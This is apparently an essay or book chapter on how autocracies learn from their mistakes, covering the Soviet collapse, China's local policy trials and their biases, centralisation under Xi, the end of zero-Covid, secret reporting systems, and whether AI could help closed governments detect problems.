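Gorbachev's government launched its campaign against drinking in May 1985, before glasnost began. Officials had been planning such measures for several years. The government banned alcohol at work, cut production, closed shops, shortened selling hours and raised prices by 25 per cent in 1985 alone. According to *Alcohol-Related Morbidity and Mortality*, a review of the research, estimated alcohol consumption fell by about 25 per cent between 1984 and 1987, and men's death rate from circulatory disease fell by 9 per cent.

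Life expectancy for Russian men reached 65 in 1987, during the Soviet anti-alcohol campaign. PRB's *High Death Rate Among Russian Men Predates Soviet Union's Demise* (2000) ranks the increase among the most dramatic that any public policy has produced. The campaign covered the whole country, so no region without it was available for comparison. But alcohol-related deaths dropped as soon as it began, and *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* treats that drop as a direct result of the campaign.

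The campaign was unpopular and cost the state tax revenue when the budget was already going into deficit. As other crises took up the government's attention, officials stopped enforcing it. People could see the queues for vodka, but they had no way of knowing whether the campaign had saved them from a heart attack.

Men's life expectancy in Russia then fell to 57 by 1994. Drinking rose by about 36 per cent between 1987 and 1993, returning to roughly its 1984 level. But men were dying younger than they had in 1980, so the return to heavy drinking can't explain the whole fall. PRB points out that measuring from 1987 also makes the 1990s look worse than they were, because 1987 was an unusually good year. Connecticut's governor made a similar mistake when he judged his speeding crackdown by comparison with an unusually bad year.

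### The enterprise law and the budget

The Law on State Enterprises of 1987 gave factory directors more control over what they made and more of the profit. It was carelessly drafted. An insider trained mainly in philosophy apparently received the job of quickly drafting its main technical features.

An invented example shows the trouble with the law. Suppose a factory sells 10,000 pairs of children's shoes at 8 roubles each and earns 80,000 roubles. When the director is free to choose, he switches to 6,000 pairs of better boots at 15 roubles and earns 90,000. The factory looks more successful and can pay higher wages, but the shops have 4,000 fewer pairs. In a market economy another firm would probably start making the cheap shoes, but Soviet factories had few competitors, so nobody did.

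According to *The Struggle to Save the Soviet Economy*, a critical review in Reviews in History of a book by the historian Chris Miller, directors across the country refused government contracts and made fewer, more expensive goods, and output and tax revenue dropped. Valery Boldin, a close adviser, recalled that the worse the effects became, the more Gorbachev accused local officials of failing to carry out the reforms. Gorbachev was getting plenty of reports by then, but he misread them.

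The budget was roughly balanced before Gorbachev took office. The deficit was 2 per cent of national income in 1985, 10 per cent in 1990 and more than 30 per cent in 1991, although Miller, who gives these figures, warns that economists dispute them. The government went on subsidising supplies for factories and farms, paid them more for what they produced, and held down prices in the shops. It borrowed abroad until lenders became reluctant, then printed money. The result was what economists call repressed inflation. Official prices could not rise, so people with more roubles bought whatever they could find, and the shelves emptied.

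Openness made the deficit harder to reduce. Reducing it meant raising prices and cutting subsidies, which would have angered almost everyone. Gorbachev did not want to use force against protesters, so he avoided measures that might provoke protests.

### Six explanations

National protests spread through the republics in the late 1980s, and in 1990 the republics elected new legislatures, in many places with real competition. In August 1991 senior figures from the KGB, the army and heavy industry detained Gorbachev and tried to take power. Their coup failed within three days, and by the end of December the 15 republics were separate states.

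Historians agree about most of these events and disagree about why they happened. Each explanation leads one to expect different evidence.

| Explanation | What the evidence should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Errors had accumulated for too long | Decline long before 1985, and leaders who could no longer see it |
| Openness revealed hidden discontent | Calm until speaking became safer, then protest that spread fast and surprised almost everyone |
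| The reforms broke a stable economy | A poor but steady economy before the reforms, and damage soon after them |
| Lobbies blocked known remedies | Leaders who understood the remedies but could not impose them |
| Oil income fell | A crisis that began when the oil price dropped |
| National movements pulled the country apart | Strong movements in the republics, and a break along their borders |

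### A state ruled by lies

Soon after the Soviet Union ended, Popper offered an explanation to a meeting of American economists. In *The Communist Road to Self-Enslavement*, Popper (1992) allowed that the lack of a free market might ultimately explain the collapse, but thought the loss of free discussion mattered more. He argued that Soviet leaders lied mainly to glorify themselves and came to depend on their own lies. Lies drove out truth as bad money drives out good, until the leaders lost the ability to think and then the ability to rule. He thought the damage depended mainly on how long the lying had gone on.

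Soviet leaders had no reliable figure for defence spending, and the Communist Party ordered its planners to be optimistic. Insiders also recalled wildly inflated estimates of how many tanks the United States could build, which encouraged the Soviet Union to spend more on its own tanks.

But Popper exaggerated when he wrote that the Soviet leaders could no longer think. They received reasonably accurate internal reports on China's market reforms, and Gorbachev read them. Stalin's government had lied more and terrified far more people, yet the country became a superpower under him. Popper could reply that the damage took decades to build up, but without a time limit his theory would fit a collapse in any year. People in countries with a free press also misjudged the Soviet Union. In 1989 foreign lenders charged it about the same interest rate as they charged Belgium or Canada.

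### Discontent that people had hidden

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) asks why revolutions so often take everyone by surprise. He starts from the fact that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Each person's silence makes the government look stronger and gives others a reason to keep quiet.

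Suppose ten colleagues in an office all dislike the government. The first will criticise it whatever happens, the second will once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for nine. The first complaint prompts the second, and soon all ten are complaining. In another office, the only difference is that the second colleague waits for two others. The first then complains alone, and the office looks loyal even though its members are almost as unhappy. If complaining becomes a little safer, so that each of the nine silent colleagues needs one fewer companion, all ten will complain there too.

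Kuran's later article *Now out of Never* applies this idea to the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe. The idea also fits much of the Soviet case, because glasnost made it safer to complain. Kuran told the political writer Yascha Mounk that people dislike hiding their views, so they have a reason to stop when they can.

Some of the discontent was visible. A CIA report of December 1982, summarised in Meduza's *'A sense of gloom'*, described apathy, cynicism and falling support for the regime. Two months earlier a Soviet official had spoken of a "very real" risk of unrest. The report drew partly on Western visitors and talkative officials in Moscow, who may not have been typical. Under Kuran's theory, observers can see discontent but can't tell how many people would act on it, and nobody could in 1982.

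Many Soviet citizens seem to have changed their minds during glasnost, as well as revealing views they already held. Mark Beissinger (2023), in *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?*, writes that the idea of Russia claiming sovereignty against the Soviet state was unimaginable in 1987. In 1990 Russia's legislature voted for it by 907 to 13, and few of those 907 deputies can have secretly wanted it for years. In Cowell's interview *The Collapse of the USSR*, the historian Vladislav Zubok describes a "supermarket shock" after 1989, when more people could travel and learned what Western shops were like. Glasnost probably both changed opinions and made people less afraid to express them, but nobody has reliable records of private opinion from before 1985 that could show how large each effect was.

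### Reforms that went wrong, or reforms that lobbies blocked

Michael Ellman and Vladimir Kontorovich collected essays by Soviet officials and economists in a 1998 book. Patterson reports that the editors concluded that perestroika was a reform from above, which the public did not force on the leadership, and that leaders botched this attempt to improve a socialist economy that still worked. The editors also doubted that an arms race with President Reagan had bankrupted the country, partly because some insiders said they had recognised his planned missile defence as a bluff.

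Zubok also puts Gorbachev's choices at the centre. According to bne IntelliNews, his book *Collapse* (2021) lists five causes that came together in a "perfect storm": American superiority in the Cold War, glasnost, the failing economy, national movements and resistance from powerful officials. He told Cowell that the part money played had greatly surprised him. The Soviet financial system had survived the Second World War, but after Gorbachev's reforms the leadership lost control of the rouble. Zubok thinks this did more damage than the national revolts, the Cold War or Chernobyl, which cost little more than 1 per cent of national income.

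Miller argues almost the opposite, that Gorbachev knew what to do and tried to follow China's example, but the defence, farming and energy lobbies were too strong. Defence alone employed about 15 million people and produced a fifth of industrial output. Gorbachev and the head of Gosplan agreed privately that they would lose their jobs if they cut the military budget. In Miller's view, political reform was Gorbachev's only way to overcome the lobbies' resistance, and he should have carried it out faster.

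Gorbachev had reason to fear these groups, since their representatives led the 1991 coup. Guriev finds the argument compelling, though he notes that Miller's choice of three lobbies rests on one reference and leaves out the party apparatus and the KGB. The review in Reviews in History objects that Gorbachev did carry out his main reforms, and that these reforms caused the harm. It adds that Miller relied heavily on documents from Gorbachev's circle, whose members preferred to say that others had obstructed them.

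Both sides are probably right about different parts of the programme. Directors were glad to choose their own products and keep more of the profit, so the enterprise law took effect. They had good reason to resist losing their subsidies, and Gorbachev never forced them to give these up. The factories therefore gained freedom without having to cover their own costs. But a fall in output so soon after the law fits Ellman and Kontorovich's account better than Miller's. The economy had been getting worse for years before the reforms, but the shops had not been emptying that fast.

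### Oil and grain

Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic reforms after 1991, blamed the collapse on an older weakness in farming. In a lecture at the American Enterprise Institute, he said that Soviet grain output had stopped growing while the cities gained 80 million people. Russia had been the world's largest grain exporter before the First World War, but the Soviet Union became the largest importer. It paid for the grain with oil and gas and eventually had to borrow, as The Christian Science Monitor's *New insights on the Soviet Union's collapse* explains. According to CBS News' *All About Oil*, Gaidar dated the collapse to 13 September 1985, the day Saudi Arabia's oil minister said his country would stop protecting the oil price. Oil had cost $35 a barrel at the start of the decade and soon fell to about $10.

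The fall in oil prices added to the Soviet Union's difficulties, but The Moscow Times' *Russia Blames Oil Prices, Ignores Real Problems* calls it a misleading explanation, and Miller doesn't count it among the main causes of the deficit. Mexico and Saudi Arabia also lost much of their income and did not break up. Gaidar's account is stronger on why the Soviet Union depended on oil. Soviet farming had performed badly for decades and the government had not fixed it, so his evidence also supports the view that errors had accumulated.

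### The republics

None of the economic explanations shows why the Soviet Union split into 15 countries. Debt crises are common and rarely have that effect. Beissinger cites a study of 69 countries since 1900, 94 per cent of which had suffered runaway inflation at some point. Such crises led to a coup attempt or mass revolt less than 7 per cent of the time.

In Beissinger's account, glasnost let people organise, and protest in one republic encouraged protest in others. By the summer of 1989 there were revolts all over the country. The elections of 1990 then gave the protest movements control of legislatures, which were much harder to suppress than crowds. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Georgia, Armenia and Moldova were openly preparing to leave the union. Soviet forces attacked protesters in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius, but most of the leadership was unwilling to use violence on the scale needed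 to stop them all. He thinks that by early 1991 nobody could have saved the union.

Beissinger was defending a theory he had published in 2002. Zubok disagrees with him about Ukraine and traces its bid for independence to the power struggle in Moscow. The Soviet crisis was also far worse than an ordinary debt crisis, with a deficit in 1991 about twice the 15 per cent of GDP that Greece reached in 2009. Part of that deficit resulted from the break-up, because some republics were by then keeping taxes that had previously gone to Moscow. The crisis in turn made republican leaders keener to leave once they saw that Moscow could no longer pay them. National movements best explain why the country split, and the failed economy helps explain why so few people tried to hold it together.

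### Failure to correct errors and the collapse

People who cite the Soviet Union in favour of open societies often merge the claim that the system could not correct its errors with the claim that it fell for that reason.

The evidence for the first claim is good, with exceptions. For twenty years before 1985, the state left its most serious economic problems unsolved, although economists had described them. But it could fix problems when doing so didn't threaten anyone's power, as it did with its reactors after Chernobyl. The strictest version of the claim would also rule out a leader like Gorbachev, who rose through the party and tried to change the system from the top.

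The second claim is much weaker. The Soviet Union left errors uncorrected for decades and collapsed when it was more open than it had been since the 1920s. North Korea has punished its critics more harshly than Brezhnev did, went through a famine in the 1990s and still exists. A closed state can apparently survive many mistakes if its rulers are willing to use enough force.

Secrecy may still have helped bring down the state indirectly, by leaving the reformers badly prepared. Soviet economists had grown up with false statistics and little contact with Western research. When the government began to reform in earnest, it had trouble telling which experts to trust. Some of the insiders who wrote for Ellman and Kontorovich in the mid-1990s still didn't understand the standard theory of inflation, years after they became free to read about it.

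## Policy experiments in China since 1978

Gorbachev's enterprise law covered factories throughout the Soviet Union, so he couldn't learn from a small trial that directors would stop making cheap goods. China's leaders began reforming in 1978, two years after Mao's death, and often tried a change in a few places first. China was then one of the world's poorest countries and now has the second-largest economy. The Communist Party still censors its critics, and voters cannot remove it. China is therefore the strongest counterexample to the claim that a country needs open criticism to correct its mistakes.

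### Household farming

Under the communes, farmers worked in teams and shared the harvest, so nobody gained much by working harder. If one family in a team of 20 families grew an extra 100 kilograms of grain and the team shared it equally, that family would get 5 kilograms. A family with its own plot that owed the state a fixed amount would keep all 100.

Late in 1978 farmers in Xiaogang, a hungry village in Anhui province, secretly divided the collective's land among their families, although the party forbade it. By their own account, they promised to bring up the children of anyone who went to prison. Anhui's party leader, Wan Li, let household farming go ahead, other poor districts took it up, and harvests rose. Deng Xiaoping, by then the country's most powerful leader, spoke in favour of it in 1980, and the central government endorsed it in 1982. By the end of 1983 nearly all of rural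 China farmed this way. The government had also raised the price it paid for grain in 1979, so household farming was not the only cause of the larger harvests.

This correction went through all four steps without a newspaper campaign or an election. The farmers already knew what was wrong. A provincial leader heard about it and chose not to punish them, and officials could compare the farmers' harvests with those of villages that still farmed in teams. In 1959 officials in Xinyang had beaten a colleague to death for trying much the same scheme. By 1978 Mao was dead, and several of his successors cared more about results than doctrine.

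### From point to surface

The German political scientist Sebastian Heilmann named China's method of policy experimentation in *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008). Local officials try out policies, and national leaders decide which to protect, stop or copy. *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (2009), also by Heilmann, adds that a local idea rarely gets far unless someone senior defends it, and that even the boldest official knows Beijing can step in.

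The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang collected nearly every government document on policy trials for *Policy Experimentation in China* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025). Their 2021 working paper describes the usual sequence. A ministry publishes guidelines and either picks the trial sites or invites volunteers, and each site writes its own plan. If the results look good, the ministry adds sites in a second or third wave, promotes the best as models, and then extends the policy to the whole country. The party calls this going "from point to surface". If the results look bad, the ministry stops adding sites and the trial lapses, usually without any announcement. The average trial lasted two and a quarter years, and 46 per cent of trials never led to a national policy.

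The table shows four of the trials that Wang and Yang describe. A prefecture is the level of government between a province and a county.

| Policy on trial | Started | Trial sites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in carbon permits | 2011 | Five cities and two provinces | National in 2021 |
| Simpler licensing for new firms | 2015 | 24 prefectures, in three waves | National in 2018 |
| Insurance against farming catastrophes | 2017 | 14 provinces, in two waves | Dropped |
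| More control over budgets for counties | 2002 | 1,246 counties, in more than ten waves | Ended in 2015 |

Officials can easily let a trial lapse, because nobody has to admit a mistake. Campbell also wanted failed policies to be easy to drop. But when a ministry drops a policy silently, outsiders may never learn why it failed.

Failed trials can still be useful. Heilmann describes how Chinese leaders realised by the mid-1980s that they had to reform state-owned firms, the bureaucracy and welfare together, because the firms provided their workers' welfare. They tried various combinations of reforms for more than a decade, and many failed while the firms' debts piled up. When the Asian financial crisis of 1997 pushed them to act, they had learned from these trials roughly what might work and what to avoid. A fast-growing private sector had given them the time to experiment.

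Other economists think this account gives Beijing too much credit. In *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, Chen, Li and Zhu (2025) used 1.8 million events recorded in local chronicles to trace 25 major reforms between 1976 and 2005. They found that many reforms began without Beijing's approval, and some against its orders. Counties far from a railway were more likely to start them, and members of the party's top committee had visited those counties less often. Reforms that began locally were associated with faster productivity growth, while those Beijing sponsored were associated mainly with higher investment. These growth results are correlations between provinces, so they are weaker evidence than the finding about where reforms began.

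Household farming supports both sides, since the villagers acted against orders but needed Wan Li's protection. In 1980 Hu Yaobang, who soon became head of the party, told local governments they could act without instructions and argue when the centre was wrong. So China did some of its best learning where control from above was loosest, which is closer to Popper's view than it first appears. But this freedom was for local officials and didn't extend to newspapers or opposition parties.

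### Why Soviet planners did not do this

Soviet planners ran some trials, and one of them, the Shchekino method, spread widely. But it left the ministries' power intact, and trials never became the normal way to make Soviet policy.

Heilmann traces China's habit of policy experimentation to the Communist Party's years as a guerrilla movement. In the 1940s the party introduced land reform region by region, because it was too weak to do so everywhere at once, and adapted the policy as it went. In his view, centralised party-states on the Soviet model never let local officials develop policies in this way.

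Yingyi Qian, Gérard Roland and Chenggang Xu argue that China could experiment because it governs through regions. A Chinese province had its own farms, factories and shops, so it could change several connected parts of its economy together, and any damage stayed mostly inside the province. A Soviet ministry ran one industry across the whole country, and a change at one of its factories could disrupt suppliers and customers thousands of miles away. Khrushchev had set up regional economic councils, but the 1965 reform abolished them. In support of this theory, Wang and Yang found that Chinese ministries ran significantly fewer trials after taking direct control of their local offices from local governments.

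The guerrilla tradition and the regional structure do not fully explain why policy experiments worked after 1978, because China had both in 1958 and still went through the famine of the Great Leap. Trials under Mao mostly copied a model that the central leadership had already chosen. China's leaders learned from trials only once they were unsure what to do and willing to find out, whereas Brezhnev's government chose to live with deadlock.

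### How fair the trials were

Wang and Yang examined whether the trials gave the central government accurate results. They identified 633 trials that central ministries ran between 1980 and 2020, and compared the sites in each trial with the places left out. The trial sites were richer than the other places in 80.7 per cent of the trials, compared with the roughly half expected if ministries had chosen sites at random. China's main planning body says that trial sites should be "fairly representative", so the ministries were breaking the government's own rule.

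Ambition explains part of the bias in the choice of trial sites. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial were 22 per cent more likely to win promotion, and places whose leaders had more to gain joined more trials. Favouritism explains another part. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, that ministry assigned the province 29 per cent more trials. Wang and Yang estimate that such motives account for nearly half of the bias. They also tested whether the bias arose because complicated policies need a capable local government, but the sites for simple policies were slightly less representative than the sites for complicated ones.

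Local governments spent almost 5 per cent more on the relevant area, such as farming or education, while a policy trial was running. Leaders hoping for promotion increased spending the most. When a policy went national, the places that adopted it did not spend extra.

To find out whether ministries allowed for both problems, Wang and Yang looked for trial sites that had been lucky. Chinese counties earn a lot of money by turning farmland into building land. How much they earn depends partly on how flat the county is and partly on national interest rates, which affect the demand for property. Neither has anything to do with whether, for example, a new kind of farm insurance works, but a county that gets a windfall during a trial will probably look more successful. Wang and Yang found that if luck of this kind doubled a county's land revenue in one year, the policy on trial there became 2.9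 percentage points more likely to go national.

They found a similar effect when the local leader changed during a trial. If the new leader's motive to seek promotion was one standard deviation stronger, the policy's chance of going national rose by 7.1 percentage points. These effects are modest, since about half of all trials lead to a national policy anyway. But luck would have made no difference if ministries had judged the policies on their merits.

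The errors carried over into national policy. Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local economic growth was 74 per cent smaller once it spread beyond the trial sites, though this figure is rough because county growth has many causes. Places that resembled the trial sites gained more than others, so trials in rich places tend to produce policies that suit rich places.

The trial of county budget reform went better. Giving counties more control over their budgets helped richer counties and hurt poorer ones, and Wang and Yang estimated that nationwide the gains and losses would have cancelled out. The first counties in the trial were rich, so the reform looked good. Over more than a decade the government added poorer counties, and it never extended the reform to the whole country. By these estimates that was the right decision, and adding the poorer counties may have led to it.

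Open countries make similar mistakes. Wang and Yang mention an American energy-saving programme whose early sites also gave too favourable a picture. Mexico avoided the problem when it tested Progresa by randomly choosing which villages started first, and a Chinese ministry could do the same without becoming more open. Wang and Yang did not estimate how China would have done if it had introduced every policy nationally from the start, and even a biased trial can reveal a disastrous policy before it is introduced nationwide.

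### Tighter control after 2013

Xi Jinping became party leader in November 2012 and set out to make local governments obey Beijing. He created central committees for important policy areas and chaired some of them himself. To measure what happened next, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million documents to the government that first proposed each one. About 82 per cent of the policies introduced between 2004 and 2020 had begun with a local government.

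China moves local leaders between prefectures, which allowed Luo and colleagues to compare the same official in different places. They found that differences between officials explained five times as much of the variation in new policies as differences between prefectures. After an official left, the spread of policies begun under that official slowed by about 40 per cent. Officials were apparently promoting their own ideas to win credit. They also avoided copying close rivals for promotion, even when the rival's prefecture was similar and the idea had worked there.

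Before 2013, an official who produced more new policies than usual (by one standard deviation) was about 8 per cent more likely to win promotion. After 2013 that advantage disappeared, and officials who were quick to carry out central orders gained a similar one. Behaviour changed accordingly:

- Policies that Beijing had initiated or promoted made up about 30 per cent of an average prefecture's policies before 2013 and reached 42 per cent afterwards.
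- A typical central policy used to reach about ten prefectures within three years, and now reaches nearly three times as many.
- Local versions of central policies became about twice as similar in wording to the originals.

The number of new trials that ministries started also fell, from a peak of 76 in 2013 to a little over half that by 2020. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, a separate study on the research website VoxChina, found that from about 2013 cities followed their provincial governments' choice of industries more closely. Under the older system, Zhejiang had ranked first among the provinces for policies that spread to other places while Xi ran it.

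Luo and colleagues tested whether central control led to worse decisions. They focused on industrial policies, which promote particular industries, because the government judges these by output, exports and patents. They measured how well an industry suited a place by how much businesses had invested in it there over the previous ten years and whether its main suppliers were nearby. Industrial policies that came from the centre were 18 to 22 per cent less suited to the places that adopted them. Wind power, for example, began in the north-west, which has plenty of wind and cheap land. After 2013 central directives pushed it into Hunan and Hubei, where the wind is weak, and some wind farms there became "ghost" projects.

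In the 2025 paper, they estimated that this poorer matching cost 580 billion yuan of industrial output a year, or roughly $80 billion. Central control also had a benefit, worth about 121 billion yuan a year, because officials who were no longer competing to invent policies had less reason to ignore their rivals' good ones. In their summary on VoxChina, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) put the lost output at 400 billion yuan. The estimates for exports differ far more, at 437 billion yuan in the paper and 32 billion in the summary, and those for patents fell from more than 10,000 a year to about 750. The exact figures are unreliable, but in both versions the costs are more than four times the benefits.

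Beijing under Xi may accept lower output to pursue aims other than growth, and it is more likely than local governments to promote industries that matter for national security. But the mismatch remained after Luo and colleagues allowed for those industries, and they found no sign that Beijing was better than local governments at picking industries with long-term promise. According to *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* (2023), some scholars think that the party needs local trials to survive. If so, it would have a reason to loosen control again.

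### The end of zero-Covid

From 2020 China tried to stop every outbreak of Covid-19 with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. For two years this kept deaths very low while the virus killed hundreds of thousands of people in the United States. Then the much faster-spreading Omicron variant made the policy far more expensive. Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months of spring 2022 under lockdown. In May the head of the World Health Organization called the policy unsustainable, and Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media. Xi Jinping defended the policy at the party congress in October.

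In late November a deadly fire in the city of Ürümqi, where residents had been living under lockdown, set off protests in several cities. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions. It had not prepared for this, and only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster vaccination. The government reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks, while outside estimates of the total run to more than a million.

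The leaders had good warning of what would happen. Early in 2022 an outbreak in Hong Kong had killed about 9,000 people, most of them old and not fully vaccinated. Hong Kong is part of China, and anyone could read its health statistics. The protests may have hastened the change, but the virus was already getting past the controls, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more to Xi. Either way, the correction came late, and the government made it so abruptly that it lost the chance to vaccinate more old people first.

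### Errors that a trial cannot reach

Heilmann warned against judging a whole political system by its best results. He thought that China learned well in foreign trade and badly in its fight against corruption, and that a severe crisis would be the hardest test of its ability to adapt.

Local trials work best when the leaders agree on the goal and don't much mind which method achieves it. Policies on trade, farming and business licences often meet those conditions, and a ministry can judge the results from figures it already collects. Trials are much less useful for a policy to which the leader has tied his reputation, because officials know which result he wants. Some policies are also hard to test in one place. For example, a city that had dropped its Covid controls alone would have infected its neighbours.

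The party also cannot easily run a trial that threatens its own position. It could let one province have independent courts or a free press and see whether corruption fell, but a successful experiment would endanger the party. Chinese leaders can therefore use trials to improve how they govern, but not to find out whether somebody else would govern better.

The government also learns little from trials about what people resent. Wang and Yang found that prefectures with recent unrest were much less likely to become trial sites, especially when the central government chose the sites. Ministries thus tend to test policies in places that are richer and calmer than average. An unpopular policy may do well there and cause trouble only when it reaches the rest of the country. China's leaders depend largely on secret reports to learn about public anger before then.

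## Secret reporting, surveillance and AI as substitutes for open criticism

Communist governments in Europe also ran large systems of secret reports. They needed them because a ruler whom people fear cannot learn what they really think, a problem known as the dictator's dilemma. The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave the standard definition in 1998: a dictator can't tell whether people worship him sincerely or because he makes them. Punishing critics makes the problem worse because it frightens others into praising him. He then knows even less, feels less safe and punishes more. The theory predicts that dictators will soon fall to coups and uprisings they did not foresee.

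One-party communist states have lasted longer on average than any other kind of dictatorship. In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), the political scientist Martin Dimitrov sets out to explain why by studying Bulgaria from 1944 to 1991 and China from 1949 onwards. He relies on reports that officials wrote for one another and never expected outsiders to read, rather than on memoirs, because retired leaders forget some things and invent others. He concludes that a dictatorship can find out how unpopular it is, but that finding out may not save it.

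### Police, party and journalists

Bulgaria and China collected information in three main ways. The security police ran networks of informants, the Communist Party had members throughout society, and journalists wrote classified reports alongside the news they published. In China these reports appeared in a bulletin called *Neibu cankao* ("internal reference"). Some reached the top leaders, who wrote comments and instructions in the margins. Governments guarded such papers closely. Someone wrote the number of spies into the KGB's annual report for 1967 by hand, presumably to keep it from the typist. Dictatorships outside the communist world, such as Chile under Augusto Pinochet, had secret police but usually no internal journalism and no party with comparable reach.

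East Germany systematically collected jokes about the government, and Bulgarian state security once reported on people's dreams. Analysts could do little with this material, since someone who tells a joke about the leader may be a rebel or may just want a laugh.

Ordinary surveillance has a more serious flaw, because people who suspect that someone is watching them will act loyal. Dimitrov told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023) that citizens' complaints were more reliable. A pensioner who writes to say her pension hasn't arrived has no reason to lie. Dimitrov had expected complaints to increase as the communist governments of eastern Europe neared collapse, but they fell. Officials at the time took the fall as a bad sign, since people complain to a government only if they think it might help. Xi Zhongxun, the father of China's present leader, likewise said that more complaints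 meant more trust.

Complaints cover only what people dare to write about. Wages and housing were fairly safe subjects, but someone who objected to one-party rule risked punishment, and local officials sometimes retaliated even over small matters. The system worked worst among ethnic minorities. In both countries the police could not recruit enough informants from these groups, and few of their members complained. Both governments then resorted to repression and forced assimilation, which probably made people even less willing to talk.

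### Why good reports did not save Bulgaria

Leaders used the reports to decide whom to buy off and whom to arrest. Suppose they read that workers at a shipyard are angry about meat shortages and that two of them are planning a strike. A government with money can send meat to the town and arrest the two. If the government has no meat to send, the anger spreads. If people are no longer afraid, arresting two of them achieves little, and the government has to choose between arresting thousands and giving way.

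By the 1980s Bulgaria's government knew in detail how unpopular it was, but economic growth had slowed and people had lost much of their fear. In the summer of 1989 its leader, Todor Zhivkov, knew that unrest was widespread and that members of the Politburo were plotting against him, but they still removed him that November. The archives suggest that security reports on public discontent, which were meant to protect Zhivkov, gave the plotters the confidence to act.

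In 1983 the Stasi, East Germany's security police, identified the peace movement in the Protestant churches as the most dangerous opposition and forecast that new groups would form around the environment, human rights and the arts. Its reports from 1988 and 1989 show that the forecast was correct, but it could not stop the groups from growing. Dimitrov therefore sees 1989 as a failure by governments to act on information they already had.

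His other examples are less flattering to the secret reporters. In April 1999, 10,000 followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement gathered outside the leaders' compound in Beijing. They had organised by email and online bulletin boards, and China's security ministries had not noticed, despite half a century of experience. By 2005 the police had caught up. When people planned an anti-Japanese march by text message, the police texted every mobile phone registered in Beijing to warn against joining, and the march did not take place.

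It is harder to show that information helps a government last longer. Communist states have lasted longer than military dictatorships, but they also controlled most jobs and had mass parties, either of which might explain the difference. Of Dimitrov's two main cases, the government with the more sophisticated security system fell. China's government may have survived 1989 largely because it ruled a mostly rural country, which was easier to satisfy than an industrial one. Dimitrov can answer that information helps only when a government has the money and the means to use it. That is plausible, but it leaves unclear how much information itself contributes to a government's survival.

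Even with an accurate report that people are unhappy, leaders don't know how many will march, which is the problem Kuran identified. The Stasi's forecast was impressive because it identified the groups that might start a protest, but predicting how far a protest will spread is harder.

### Angry people and bad policies

Most of these reports were about threats to the government, and a policy can be bad without threatening anybody in power. Public anger is also a poor guide to whether a policy works. A report on the public mood would have counted against Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, which was unpopular while it was lengthening men's lives. Such a report would have counted in favor of DARE, a course that American parents liked but that did nothing to reduce drug use.

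*What the Party Wanted to Know* (Dimitrov, 2014) draws on about 2,000 files found during repairs to the state archive in Sofia. The files show that Bulgaria's communist leaders read complaints partly to find out where officials were corrupt or failing to carry out policies. Leaders could correct such errors without newspapers reporting them. But complaints are much better at revealing that a local manager has sold the cement for a block of flats than that the national housing plan is a mistake. Showing that the plan is a mistake requires comparing it with an alternative, and the person best placed to do so usually works for the ministry that wrote it.

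Leaders may also receive a warning and reject it. China's internal bulletin already existed when the famine began, and Mao had seen a report of widespread hunger before he purged Peng Dehuai.

The end of zero-Covid may be a milder case. In *Martin Dimitrov on 'Dictatorship and Information'*, Dimitrov told Marquis that China's leaders knew how unpopular the policy was before the protests of November 2022, and that the protests gave them a pretext to drop it. He admits that the archives that could settle this are still closed. If he is right, secret reports informed the leaders of the discontent, but the government still continued the lockdowns for months.

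Over time, a dictator may also surround himself with people who are less able to tell him he is wrong. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a working paper published by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models how this happens. Repression makes a dictator safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence. Those subordinates are more likely to let him make a disastrous decision. This can happen even in a dictatorship with well-developed institutions. It suggests that a reporting system can keep running smoothly while the people reading the reports get worse at judging them.

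### Cameras, informants and petitions

China has cameras almost everywhere and monitors what people write online, but the political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* that the cameras matter less than a fairly small number of secret police officers who direct millions of informants, according to The Signal (2024). Dimitrov agrees, and calculates that China has had more secret police informants than East Germany, the country usually cited for having so many. A camera can record that four people met in a flat, but the police need someone who was there to tell them whether the four discussed a protest.

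Technology has not made petitions, the more honest channel, work better either. In most Chinese provinces more than half of all petitions now arrive online, and in some the share is 80 per cent. Petitioning is easier than ever, but the rate keeps falling. Dimitrov argues that people don't bother because officials seldom respond. China's government seems to want the petitions, since in 2023 it put the office that handles them directly under the cabinet.

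People have protested more as they have petitioned less. Dimitrov and Zhu Zhang analysed 65,000 protests in China between 2013 and 2016. The police were present at most of them and used force at more than a tenth, and the authorities rarely compromised. The data end in 2016 because the police detained the man collecting them, and the government thereby lost a free source of information about its own country. A court later convicted him of provoking quarrels.

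### Whether AI could solve the problem

Artificial intelligence might help closed governments find problems because it can read far more than any police force could. Harari argues that totalitarian governments in the twentieth century collected more information than they could use, and that AI turns this excess into an advantage because it finds more patterns when it has more data. Barcelona City Council's *Nexus*, a review of his book, calls the possible result efficient totalitarianism. Software could, for example, sort a million online petitions overnight and detect that forty villages along one river were all reporting the same illness.

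AI might also let leaders bypass frightened officials. If Beijing had been able to estimate harvests from satellite images in 1959, it could have seen that Xinyang's crop was poor, whatever the prefecture reported.

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, takes the opposite view, that AI can weaken dictatorships by feeding their own beliefs back to them. AI learns from data, and in a closed state fear and censorship have already distorted much of that data.

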